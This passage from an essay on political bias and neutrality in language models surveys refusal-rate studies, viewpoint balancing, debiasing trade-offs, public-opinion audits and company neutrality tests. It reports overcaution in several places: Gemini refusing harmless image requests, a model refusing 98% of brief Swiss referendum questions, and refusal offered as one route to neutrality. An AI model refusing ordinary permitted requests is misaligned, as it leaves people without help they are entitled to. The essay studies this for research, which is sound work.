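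Whatever the definition, developers have a lot of freedom in deciding what a model refuses. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on the same requests for help in shifting power from one party to another and found average refusal rates from 1.3% to 35.2%. Small changes in a request can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a Gemini model refused 98% of brief questions in German about Swiss referendums, but only 13% when the researchers supplied the full context. A company can also change its refusal threshold quickly. After xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored poorly on SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tracks whether models will help with controversial speech, xAI edited the system prompt and the reasoning version's score rose from 77.5% to 94.1%. The change benefited users who disliked the old threshold, but nobody consulted those who preferred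 it.

### Balancing viewpoints

Viewpoint balancing means making a model present opposing positions on a contested question, in proportions that somebody has chosen. The simplest method is to ask for this in the system prompt. Phan and colleagues instead build it into training. For each topic, they generate one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer as anchors. A second model then scores each new answer from 1 to 5 by where it falls between the anchors, and a 3 gets the highest reward. They multiply this reward by a helpfulness score, so a useless answer gets no reward, however balanced it is.

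Phan and colleagues need both scores because a model rewarded only for symmetry learns to hedge everything equally, while one rewarded only for helpfulness argues for whichever side the user's wording favors. Training on both scores raised a small open model from 21% to 62% on a measure of even treatment and from 52% to 95% on helpfulness, ahead of every leading model they tested. So developers can train for balance if they can define it. Phan and colleagues define it as the midpoint between the anchors, which another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote. They acknowledge that lopsided anchors would teach the trained model a lopsided version of balance, and that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus.

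Someone also has to choose which subjects to pair. Phan and colleagues match Obama with Reagan and treat Islam as the left's counterpart to Christianity. Someone could object that an attack on a minority religion does more harm than an attack on a majority one, so treating them identically is unfair. I think the objection has some merit as a point about harm, but it is a poor excuse for unequal treatment in a model that is presented as applying one rule to every religion.

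Suppose the user asks again whether her city should shift police money to social services. The developer has to decide which positions the answer includes. Keeping the budget as it is looks moderate if the other options are cutting and raising it, but cutting it looks moderate if the other options are abolishing the department and keeping the budget as it is. Adding or dropping one position at the edge changes which view looks moderate, and including every position would make the answer unreadable.

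The developer must also decide how much space to give each position. If 60% of residents want to keep the budget, 25% want to raise it and 15% want to cut it, a 300-word answer could give each position 100 words, or 180, 75 and 45 words respectively. Equal space makes a minority view look more popular than it is, but proportional space may leave too little room to explain an unfamiliar idea. The developer could also allot space by the strength of the evidence or by expert opinion, which might give different proportions again.

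Order has an effect too. Phan and colleagues point out that a speech sounds worse if a writer mentions its good reception first and its controversial claims second than if the writer reverses them. A developer could shuffle the order at random. That would make the model fair on average, but each user would still read one order. (Whether readers on opposite sides would approve of the result is something researchers can measure separately.)

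The developer also has to decide which questions get this treatment. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), researchers told models to answer a range of questions with yes or no. The models nearly always complied, but sometimes gave a balanced answer instead, mostly on abortion and LGBT rights.

The main objection to balancing is that it can mislead people about the facts. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of the ways news can be slanted, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite clear evidence or consensus for one of them. Its example is a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thought it fine for others to keep questioning it. Journalists usually create false balance out of a well-meant wish to hear both sides, which makes sense for opinions but not for facts such as a birthplace. Adding a correction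 may not help, since there is evidence that merely repeating a false claim can sway an audience.

Somebody has to decide which questions are settled, and people often disagree about that. Timoneda had to decide before collecting any data. He classed abortion and Catalan independence as contested, and climate change and the condemnation of Nazism as settled. On climate, the correct answer was that warming is human-caused and serious. The human cause is a scientific finding, but "serious" is also a judgment about how much the damage matters, although few people who accept the science would reject it. On Catalonia, he scored the answer that the parties should resolve the matter within the constitutional framework as leaning toward Spain, though a Spanish constitutional lawyer might well have called it neutral.

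The objection and the reply each seem right to me, about different things. People can dispute where the boundary between settled and open questions lies without making every question near it open, and a model that gave equal time to the claim that Obama was born in Kenya would be misinforming people. It helps to split a question into parts. What happened to crime after a city cut its police budget may be settled even if whether other cities should do the same is not, and a model can be firm about the first and balanced about the second. But someone still has to decide how much agreement is enough to call a question settled, and among whom. A developer that does so too early shuts out dissenters who may turn out to be right, while one that waits too long tells users that nobody knows something that is well established.

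Current models are fairly good at keeping to a position once someone has decided what it should be. Timoneda found that five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism for every user, while Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether three models would switch to false balance when a user expressed doubts about science. None did, and a Llama model asserted the scientific consensus nearly three times as often as before.

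### What happens to the other biases

A developer that corrects one bias may make another worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) tested four techniques on ten models. Two find a direction in the model's internal state that separates, for example, "he is" from "she is", and subtract it. A third edits some of the model's parameters, and the fourth adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The researchers aimed each technique at one kind of bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and then measured all four, for a total of 160 experiments and 640 measurements.

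They used a test called StereoSet. A typical item begins "My neighbor is Hispanic" and offers a stereotyped continuation (he doesn't speak English), one that goes against the stereotype (he went to college and is a teacher), and an irrelevant one about dogs. The test records how often the model prefers a sensible continuation to the irrelevant one, and how often it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. If $L$ is the first percentage and $S$ the second, the combined score is

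$$L \times \frac{\min(S,\ 100-S)}{50},$$

which is highest when the model is always sensible and picks the stereotype exactly half of the time.

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of the experiments, and it got significantly worse for other biases in 31.5% of the measurements. Techniques aimed at racial bias, for instance, lowered the score for profession by 3.2 points on average. Chand and colleagues suggest that models don't store race, religion and gender separately, so a correction to one also affects the others.

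The combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so 31.5% isn't the share of cases in which the model became more prejudiced. The researchers did find many cases in which stereotyping fell for the target and rose elsewhere. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the religion test had only 78 items. Smaller models generally lost more coherence than larger ones, and the same rates may not hold for today's much larger models. Still, the study is a good reason to measure more than the bias being corrected.

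The developer still has to decide what to do with the measurements, such as whether to accept a technique that reduces gender stereotypes but strengthens religious ones. The 50% target is also a choice. It assumes that a model should assign equal probability to a stereotype and its opposite, which is one of several possible standards, as it was for the nurse's pronoun.

### Google's image generator in February 2024

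In early 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began making pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing images of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and complaining of what Gizmodo (2024) describes as an apparent refusal to depict white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported on February 22 that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke" and that Google had paused the feature.

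The next day a senior vice president explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. It did so because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

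The Vikings were an easy case because Google and its critics shared a standard by which they were inaccurate. Raghavan called such images embarrassing and wrong, and said that a user who asks for a white veterinarian with a dog should get one. He apologised for how the correction had worked but defended its purpose, which many of the critics objected to. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some people blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw an honest but clumsy attempt to show variety.

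They were disagreeing about pictures where the user hadn't specified anyone's ethnicity. Raghavan bases his argument on the product's users worldwide. Someone else might prefer the population of the user's own country, or the mix the training images produced, and each choice would make a different set of pictures count as biased. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on. Testing would catch more pictures like those of the Vikings, but it couldn't determine which population the dog walkers should represent.

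## Public opinion as the standard

Public opinion has a practical advantage over other standards because pollsters have already measured it. To check a model's answers about police funding, a developer can ask it a pollster's question and compare its answers with those of several thousand people. Researchers have made such comparisons since 2023, and much of the evidence that language models lean left comes from these audits or similar questionnaires.

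### Comparing a model with a survey

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health, along with the respondents' answers. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They measured the probability that each model gave to each answer letter as the next token, and treated these probabilities as the model's opinion distribution, the share of its answers that would fall on each option. They then compared this with the distribution for US adults as a whole and for 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

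The comparison has to take account of the order of the options. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance $W$, which is the least movement that would turn one distribution into the other, counting one step for each option that a person has to move along. With $N$ options, nobody can move more than $N-1$ steps, so the score for a question is

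$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}.$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the model and the public are at opposite ends of the scale. The researchers average the score over all the questions.

Suppose a question has three options, and an auditor compares one model with two countries.

| | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Alignment with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 10% | 0% | |
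| Country X | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Country Y | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.975 |

For country X's answers to match the model's, 40 in every 100 people would have to move two steps, from "disagree" to "agree". That is an average of 0.8 steps per person, which gives the model a score of 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.60 with X. In country Y, 5 in every 100 people would have to move one step, an average of 0.05 steps per person, which gives a score of 1 − 0.05/2 = 0.975. The model is therefore much closer to public opinion in Y than in X. If the developer retrained it to match X exactly, its score with Y would fall from 0.975 to 0.625.

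In OpinionQA, all 60 groups were closer in opinion to the American public than any of the models were. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models trained only on bulk text came closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closer to liberals, graduates and the well-off. All the models matched poorly with people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. OpenAI had reported that the raters for an earlier model were mostly young and university-educated, with almost nobody over 65. This fits the pattern, but Santurkar and colleagues couldn't confirm that similar people had rated the models they tested.

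The most heavily trained of these models, text-davinci-003, typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option. More than 99% of its answers about Joe Biden expressed approval, a level no large group of real Democrats would reach. An auditor who looked only at each group's most popular answer would still have called the model a good match for Democrats.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Unlike the original method, theirs used a distance that ignores the order of the options. They tested one Anthropic model, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.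 Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. When the questions were in Russian, the model's answers still weren't closest to those of Russians.

### Current models

The models in those two studies are long obsolete, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports OpinionQA scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 of 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans. On a question with four options, the difference is about a seventh of the step from one option to the next, averaged across people. The model is closer to Democrats, but this lean is small compared with its distance from either party.

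In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) ran a larger audit in Europe. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 47 questions about values and opinions, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The models' answers were closer to those of richer, better-educated and less religious people. By country, they were closest to those of Swedes and furthest from those of Bulgarians. Adjusting for differences in characteristics such as age, education and religion hardly changed the gaps between countries.

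The models' overall scores ran from 0.581 to 0.745, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model represents people well. Wightman and colleagues measured how far each model's most common answer was from each person's answer. If a public were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answered 3 would score 0.76 by their formula and one that always answered 1 would score 0.60, though each would match only a fifth of the public. Claude Opus 4.7 did tend to answer at the midpoint. The main comparison also left out eight questions that at least one model wouldn't answer. Several of these were on controversial topics, where a user might most want to know how a model leans.

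### Whether survey answers predict anything else

Few users give a chatbot a multiple-choice survey, and Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argued in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that answers in this format may be a poor guide to what a model writes in ordinary use. They used the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz of 62 statements with no neutral option. When they let ten models answer freely, even the most compliant failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and some never picked one. Most earlier researchers had insisted on a choice. Röttger and colleagues tested several prompts that did this, the strongest of which told the model that the user would lose his job and his grandmother would die if it did not pick an option.

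The researchers then asked two of the models, GPT-3.5 and a small model from the French company Mistral, to write something like a blog post that took a clear position on each statement. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's model did so on 23. Neither switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement, so the format seems to push answers toward disagreement. Even a small change of wording, asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved it further on the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The researchers recommend testing models on the tasks people use them for, varying the wording, and limiting any conclusion to the setting tested.

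Defenders of questionnaires have two replies. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested 8,000 questions and found models fairly consistent across rewordings, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. But the models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia, which matter most here. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the compass test because models lean the same way on many different questionnaires. This addresses doubts about a single test, but not doubts about questionnaires in general. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, also found serious limitations when they checked whether survey-based measures of a model's culture were stable and carried over from one set of issues to another.

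A better response is to test models on realistic tasks. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,916 kinds of writing request with 212 political issues, all taken from real conversations with chatbots, to make about 2.5 million prompts. The study tested eight models from late 2024 and compared their texts with the opinions of American voters on 20 issues. On 17 of these, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, and on 10 the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. The voters were volunteers on a website, so they may not be typical. Still, the leftward lean that questionnaires had found in the United States also appeared in ordinary writing.

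*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compared 66 models with Swiss members of parliament on a questionnaire and found the usual agreement with the left. But when leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums after reading the official summaries, most were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority 98% of the time and Grok 60% of the time. Grok voted yes on only three proposals and rejected those of the left and the right about equally, so it seems to have been more averse to change than partisan. GPT-5.4's figure may be inflated, since the results of these votes are public and the model may have learned them in training.

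### Six chatbots and the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Chalmers University of Technology, applied the newer method to the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. They worded each request in neutral, positive and negative versions and gave them all to six models, which produced 148,302 texts. Another model sorted the texts into five grades, which the researchers converted to scores from +2 (wholly in favour) to −2 (wholly against). For 97 of the proposals, they could compare the average score with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, taken from voting-advice websites.

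Most of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resembled one another. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. For example, it favoured making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other five averaged about zero. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology concluded in its October announcement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), that the models usually end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

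That conclusion needs some care because the wording of the prompts may explain part of the pattern, as Bruinsma and colleagues accept. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which sounds like a request for the case in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal in the neutral version. On average, texts from the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although the two proposals have opposing aims.

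The scoring also makes it hard to tell moderation from closeness to a party. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on everything. The websites have no neutral answer for parties, so that model would come out nearest to whichever party most often chose a plain "agree" or "disagree" over the stronger version. An average can also hide a lot of variety. Grok's score of −0.46 on a third legal gender came from 12 texts in favour, 25 balanced ones and 37 against. A Swede who asked Grok for help with this topic could have received any of the three, depending on the type of text requested, such as a speech or a caption.

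The human check of the sorting was unfinished when the paper appeared, and the researchers didn't test longer conversations in which a chatbot has learned something about the user. They compared the models with parties, and a party's voters may disagree with it on particular proposals. So the study is good evidence of how the models differ from one another but much weaker evidence of whether any of them represents Swedes.

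### From a gap to a correction

Even if an audit had none of these problems and showed that a model's answers were far from the public's, it wouldn't follow that the developer should move them closer. That conclusion also requires the premise that a model's answers ought to match the public's, which no survey can establish. The researchers who started these audits didn't assert it. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and warn against optimising for it indiscriminately, and Durmus and colleagues write that they aim to measure, not to prescribe. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), who favour a different standard in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that this literature doesn't argue that the distribution of public opinion is neutral. But a word like "misalignment" makes a gap sound like a fault, and some researchers treat it as one. *Cultural Misalignment in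 Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, offers targeted fine-tuning as the remedy.

Public opinion is easy to defend as the standard when a model is asked what people think. If a user asks how many people in her city want to shift police money to social services, and the model's answer is 70% when polls show 15%, the answer is wrong. If she asks whether the city should shift the money, an answer of yes is an opinion, and a poll showing that most residents disagree doesn't make it false.

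Models can be good at estimating public opinion but poor at answering as a representative public would. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimate how particular groups of Europeans had answered survey questions. On recent opinion surveys, about 6% of a group's answers would have had to change for the estimates to be exact. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) instead had six models answer as 640 imaginary Koreans, one at a time. The results missed the real shares by 23 to 31 percentage points, and GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini. Durmus and colleagues had found the same problem on a smaller scale. When they told their model to answer as a Russian would, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, compared with about 31% of real Russians. So a developer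 who wants a model to inform people about public opinion should have it report estimates rather than rely on it to imitate the public.

Matching the public is also a strange goal for a model that gives opinions. If 60% of the public says yes to a question and 40% says no, a model gets a perfect score by saying yes to six users in ten and no to the other four. Each user sees only one answer, chosen by chance. A model that always sided with the majority would score 0.60. A third model might tell every user that the public is split 60 to 40 and explain why. That seems the most representative answer of the three, but the audit can't score it because it doesn't pick an option.

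The first model reproduces the existing mix of opinion, so it would presumably disturb that mix less than a chatbot that always gives the same answer, which may pull the whole country toward that answer if millions of people consult it. But the third model has this advantage too, without choosing anyone's answer at random.

### Which public

Anyone who accepts the premise must then choose which public to use, and the example of countries X and Y shows how much the choice can matter. Most international audits use national publics, partly because the surveys are organised by country. But a national average hides disagreements within the country. Santurkar and colleagues note that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

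A developer might prefer to use voters' opinions as the standard, since voters decide the policies. But the winning share in the Swiss referendums was sometimes as low as 50.4%, so a model that agreed with the winners would have left out the views of nearly half the voters. A developer could also use the opinions of its users, weighting their ratings as it likes. But users choose their chatbot, and *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) warns that if people sort themselves by party, training each model on its own users' feedback can make the models diverge. Each model could then represent its users well while the country ended up with one chatbot for the left and another for the right.

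One could also give more weight to the people an issue affects most. On whether Swedish nurses should report undocumented migrants, these would include the migrants themselves, who can't vote and whom a survey is unlikely to reach. On police funding, they would include people who live where crime is high and people whom the police often stop. These may be the same people, and they may have mixed feelings. There is no neutral way to decide who is most affected. Someone who thinks mainly about victims of crime will choose different people from someone who thinks mainly about victims of the police.

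### When the majority is wrong

Majorities can be mistaken about facts, such as the size of a budget cut. When they are, a model should give the correct figure and perhaps mention that many people believe otherwise. Hardly anyone who wants models to represent public opinion would dispute this.

Prejudice is a harder problem. GlobalOpinionQA includes questions on whether men make better business executives than women, and whether employers should favour natives over immigrants when jobs are scarce. In a country where most people agreed that men make better executives, a developer could raise its model's score by training it to agree. Many people there would then consult the model about whom to promote. Wightman and colleagues' survey included questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, on which most of the models either refused to answer or supported equal rights. They suggest that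 this may partly explain why the models' answers matched those of religious people less well. If so, closing that gap would mean making the models less supportive of equal rights.

The obvious fix is to follow public opinion except on matters of fact and basic rights. Röttger and colleagues take something like this view in *IssueBench*, saying that models should consistently oppose racism and domestic violence however users prompt them. This is sensible, but it requires a standard other than public opinion for choosing the exceptions. People also disagree about what the exceptions should be. Three Swedish parties strongly support a third legal gender, and many of their members would call it a matter of rights, while the four parties that strongly oppose it would probably call it an ordinary policy question that voters can decide.

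A survey also records what people say before they have heard much argument, and some would change their minds if they heard more. This is one reason for using deliberative processes.

### What representativeness is still good for

These objections count against public opinion as a target, but a developer who ignores it will still end up with a model that reflects somebody's opinions. The majority may be prejudiced, but a few hundred young graduates have prejudices too, and fewer people to point them out. OpenAI's early models gave less weight to the views of widowed people, apparently by accident, and the developer might never have noticed without a survey to compare with.

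Poor representation can also make a model less useful to some people. *IssueBench* found that the more favourably GPT-4o-mini wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to get the model to write against that issue. Someone who agrees with the model's default therefore gets a better speech than a neighbour who disagrees, even though both asked for the same kind of help. This gives the developer a reason to act whether or not the majority is right. The remedy is to make the model help both people equally well, which doesn't require changing its default to the average of their views.

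Public opinion is also useful for checking what a model leaves out. If 40% of a city's residents hold a view about the police budget and the model's answer doesn't mention it, the answer is a poor guide to the debate in that city, whether or not the view is correct. Including common views is a weaker requirement than matching the distribution of opinion, because the model can explain a view without adopting it.

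A gap between a model's answers and public opinion is a reason to look for the cause. If almost nobody over 65 rated the answers, the developer should recruit older raters, even if the overall score barely changes. If the gap comes from the model's refusal to agree that men make better executives, the developer should not correct it.

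## Political neutrality as the standard

A developer that doesn't want its model to side with the majority could make it neutral instead. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", and Anthropic and Google say much the same about their models. Most people would agree that a chatbot should be neutral. But political philosophers, who have argued for decades about what it means for a state to be neutral, use the word in at least three senses, and these lead to different answers for the user who asks about police funding.

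### Aim, effect and treatment

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls discusses neutrality of aim, which means that the state does nothing intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine", a person's overall view of right and wrong and of how to live. Under a closely related idea, neutrality of justification, the state may not defend its policies by claiming that one way of life is better than another. A developer is neutral in both senses if it doesn't choose its instructions to help one side and its reasons for them don't assume that one side is right. An instruction to report the best available evidence would pass. If the evidence on crisis teams is encouraging, the model's answer may make readers more willing to shift the police money, but the developer would still have been neutral in aim.

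Neutrality of effect requires that neither side gain. Suppose the developer tests an answer that gives both sides equal space and finds that support for shifting the money rises from 40% to 46% among people who read it. The answer has helped one side, though nobody intended it to. To be neutral in effect, the developer would have to strengthen the case against the shift until the rise disappeared, perhaps by leaving out good evidence.

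The philosopher Alan Patten defends neutrality of treatment, the view that the state should give rival ways of life the same kind of help and accept whatever happens to them. A developer following this idea might have its model give each side 150 words and equal care, without adjusting for how readers react.

One developer would therefore give the user the evidence as it stands, another would give both sides equal space, and a third would give whatever mixture leaves her opinion unchanged.

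Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impracticable, because any set of free institutions will help some ways of life spread and cause others to fade. He kept neutrality of aim, but he applied it to religions and philosophies of life, not to budgets. A liberal state has to fund its police at some level, and in doing so it sides with some citizens against others. It remains neutral in Rawls's sense unless it sets the budget to promote, for instance, one religion. So people who want a chatbot to take no side on police funding ask more of it than Rawls asked of the state. Their standard is closer to what many countries expect of a civil servant or a public broadcaster.

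### Raz's doubts

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats neutrality as helping or hindering the parties to an equal degree. What counts as hindering is often hard to say. If a city council plans to leave the police budget alone, a chatbot that refuses to discuss the budget makes that plan a little more likely to go ahead. Campaigners for change might say that the chatbot's developer has helped the council, while the council's supporters might say that it has stayed out of the matter. The two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree, because they are comparing the refusal with different baselines. Raz thought that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and he didn't conclude that it is meaningless.

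Raz also doubted that states should be neutral. He valued people's freedom to run their own lives, but thought it was valuable only when they used it for something worthwhile. He therefore thought a government may encourage good ways of life and discourage worthless ones. One could say the same about a chatbot. If a developer had excellent grounds for thinking that one policing policy would save lives, it would be odd to hide this to be fair to the other side.

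Liberals can partly answer the doubt about the baseline with Patten's version of neutrality, since one can often check whether two sides received the same help without predicting who will win. They defend neutrality as desirable by arguing that people can reasonably disagree about what is worthwhile, so a government that uses everyone's taxes to promote one view fails to respect those who reject it. They accept that this argument rests on values such as tolerance, and they want the state to be neutral only between ways of life.

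Much of this reply depends on the state's power, which a company doesn't have. People can't opt out of taxes or the police, but they can switch chatbots. Newspapers endorse candidates without wronging their readers. Gab, a right-wing social media site, offers a model called Arya that it says it built on Christian values and conservative principles, and it is hard to see what duty this breaks. American companies also have free-speech rights. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) cite Supreme Court rulings that protect companies' content moderation decisions as speech. They also assert that the philosophical principles about states carry over to AI developers, but they give little argument for this.

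There are better arguments for holding a company to neutrality. If a few companies supply most of the answers and their models all lean the same way, switching chatbots won't help a dissatisfied user much. A company that tells users its model has no political bias also owes them that neutrality, even though it was free not to promise it.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons for thinking it impossible:

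- Every response on a political topic takes some kind of position, and neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility.
- No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderates hold a political position too.
- Doing nothing favours the stronger side.
- Nobody can verify neutrality, since consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.
- Models learn from biased texts and raters, and because their answers vary at random, a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer on a particular occasion.

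These points don't show that every kind of neutrality is impossible. The appeal to tolerance rules out a model that is neutral about everything, but hardly anyone wants one. Fisher and colleagues allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for someone who accepts that it rests on tolerance. The point about moderates applies to a model that argues for a medium-sized police budget, but not to one that describes what people who want a larger, smaller or unchanged budget believe, since a model can describe all three positions without holding the middle one.

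Inaction favours the stronger side, which is a serious problem for neutrality of effect but not for neutrality of aim or treatment. Neutrality is hard to verify, but that doesn't make it impossible. A company might be neutral without anyone being able to prove it, and researchers can partly measure effects by comparing the opinions of people who did and didn't read an answer, as in experiments that Fisher and colleagues themselves cite. The technical points show that neutrality is hard to achieve with current methods. Randomness in single answers doesn't rule out neutrality over many answers, just as a coin can be fair even though each toss lands on one side.

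A developer can make a model treat political positions neutrally once someone has decided which positions deserve equal treatment, on which questions, and what equal treatment means. People disagree about all three, so a developer can follow the resulting rule perfectly and still face a reasonable complaint that the rule is slanted.

Fisher and colleagues still want developers to aim for neutrality, and they propose eight approximations to it. Some apply to single answers, some to a whole system, and one to all the AI systems in use together.

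| Approximation | Applies to | On police funding | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Single answers | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing, and refusing only one side is a bias |
| Avoidance | Single answers | The model gives a related fact, such as the current budget | The user may be frustrated, or take the figure as an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | Single answers | The model presents every reasonable view | Somebody must decide what is reasonable, and answers get long |
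| Output transparency | Single answers | The model takes a side and labels its answer as slanted | The answer may persuade people despite the label |
| Uniform neutrality | A system | The model answers every user alike and treats comparable topics alike | No personalisation, and a uniform answer can still be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | A system | The model mirrors each user's politics | Users meet fewer opposing views |
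| System transparency | A system | The developer publishes the model's known leanings | A bias can sway even users who know about it |
| Neutrality through diversity | All systems | Models with different leanings compete | Contradictory answers confuse people, and some models may be unsafe |

These "approximations" of political neutrality are better seen as rival views about what neutrality is. A model with uniform neutrality tells a socialist and a conservative the same thing about the police, while a model with reflective neutrality tells each of them what they already think. These can't both be close to a single ideal, so a developer still has to choose between them.

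Fisher and colleagues also had to make such choices when they tested models. They decided that opinion questions should get several viewpoints, but that questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights should get a direct answer. By this measure Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly on the human rights questions, because it offered a range of views 69% of the time. Most people would probably agree that questions about slavery should get a direct answer, but the Declaration also includes rights to paid holidays and social security, which political parties argue about.

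They also suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings on economic and social questions, along with the likely sources of those leanings. They leave open who should decide what goes on it.

### How companies test for neutrality

Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", so the company had to choose one to build its test. The test uses pairs of prompts that make the same sort of request from opposite sides. One prompt might ask for an essay on why a city should shift police money to social services, and the other for an essay on why it shouldn't. An AI grader compares the two responses, and a long defence of one position paired with a single sentence for the other would score poorly. The grader also checks how often the model acknowledges opposing perspectives and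 how often it refuses. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that the 2025 version had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports that two Claude models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness that year, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's grader was a version of Claude, so the company had GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one of the responses sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader might do this when a model writes a speech for one campaigner and gives the other a polite overview, because neither response is hostile. Whether the model has treated the two campaigners equally depends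 on whether equal treatment means equal courtesy or equal help.

OpenAI published its own test in October 2025, based on five kinds of political bias it had identified. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal, and emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the versions range from a complaint about "racist border militarization" to a demand that the military stop an invasion. A GPT-5 model grades each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The two older models tested, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly charged liberal prompts produced more biased responses than charged conservative ones did. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

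OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes recipes, code and everything else people ask about, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased without contradicting OpenAI's figure.

Stray and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta test their models for political bias with opaque methods, consider only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, and don't have people evaluate the answers. They prefer to ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of an answer. The criticism of opacity is too harsh on Anthropic, which has published its method and prompts. The criticism about human evaluation is fair, because an AI grader's instructions come from the company whose model is being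 tested.

### Asking people which party an answer favours

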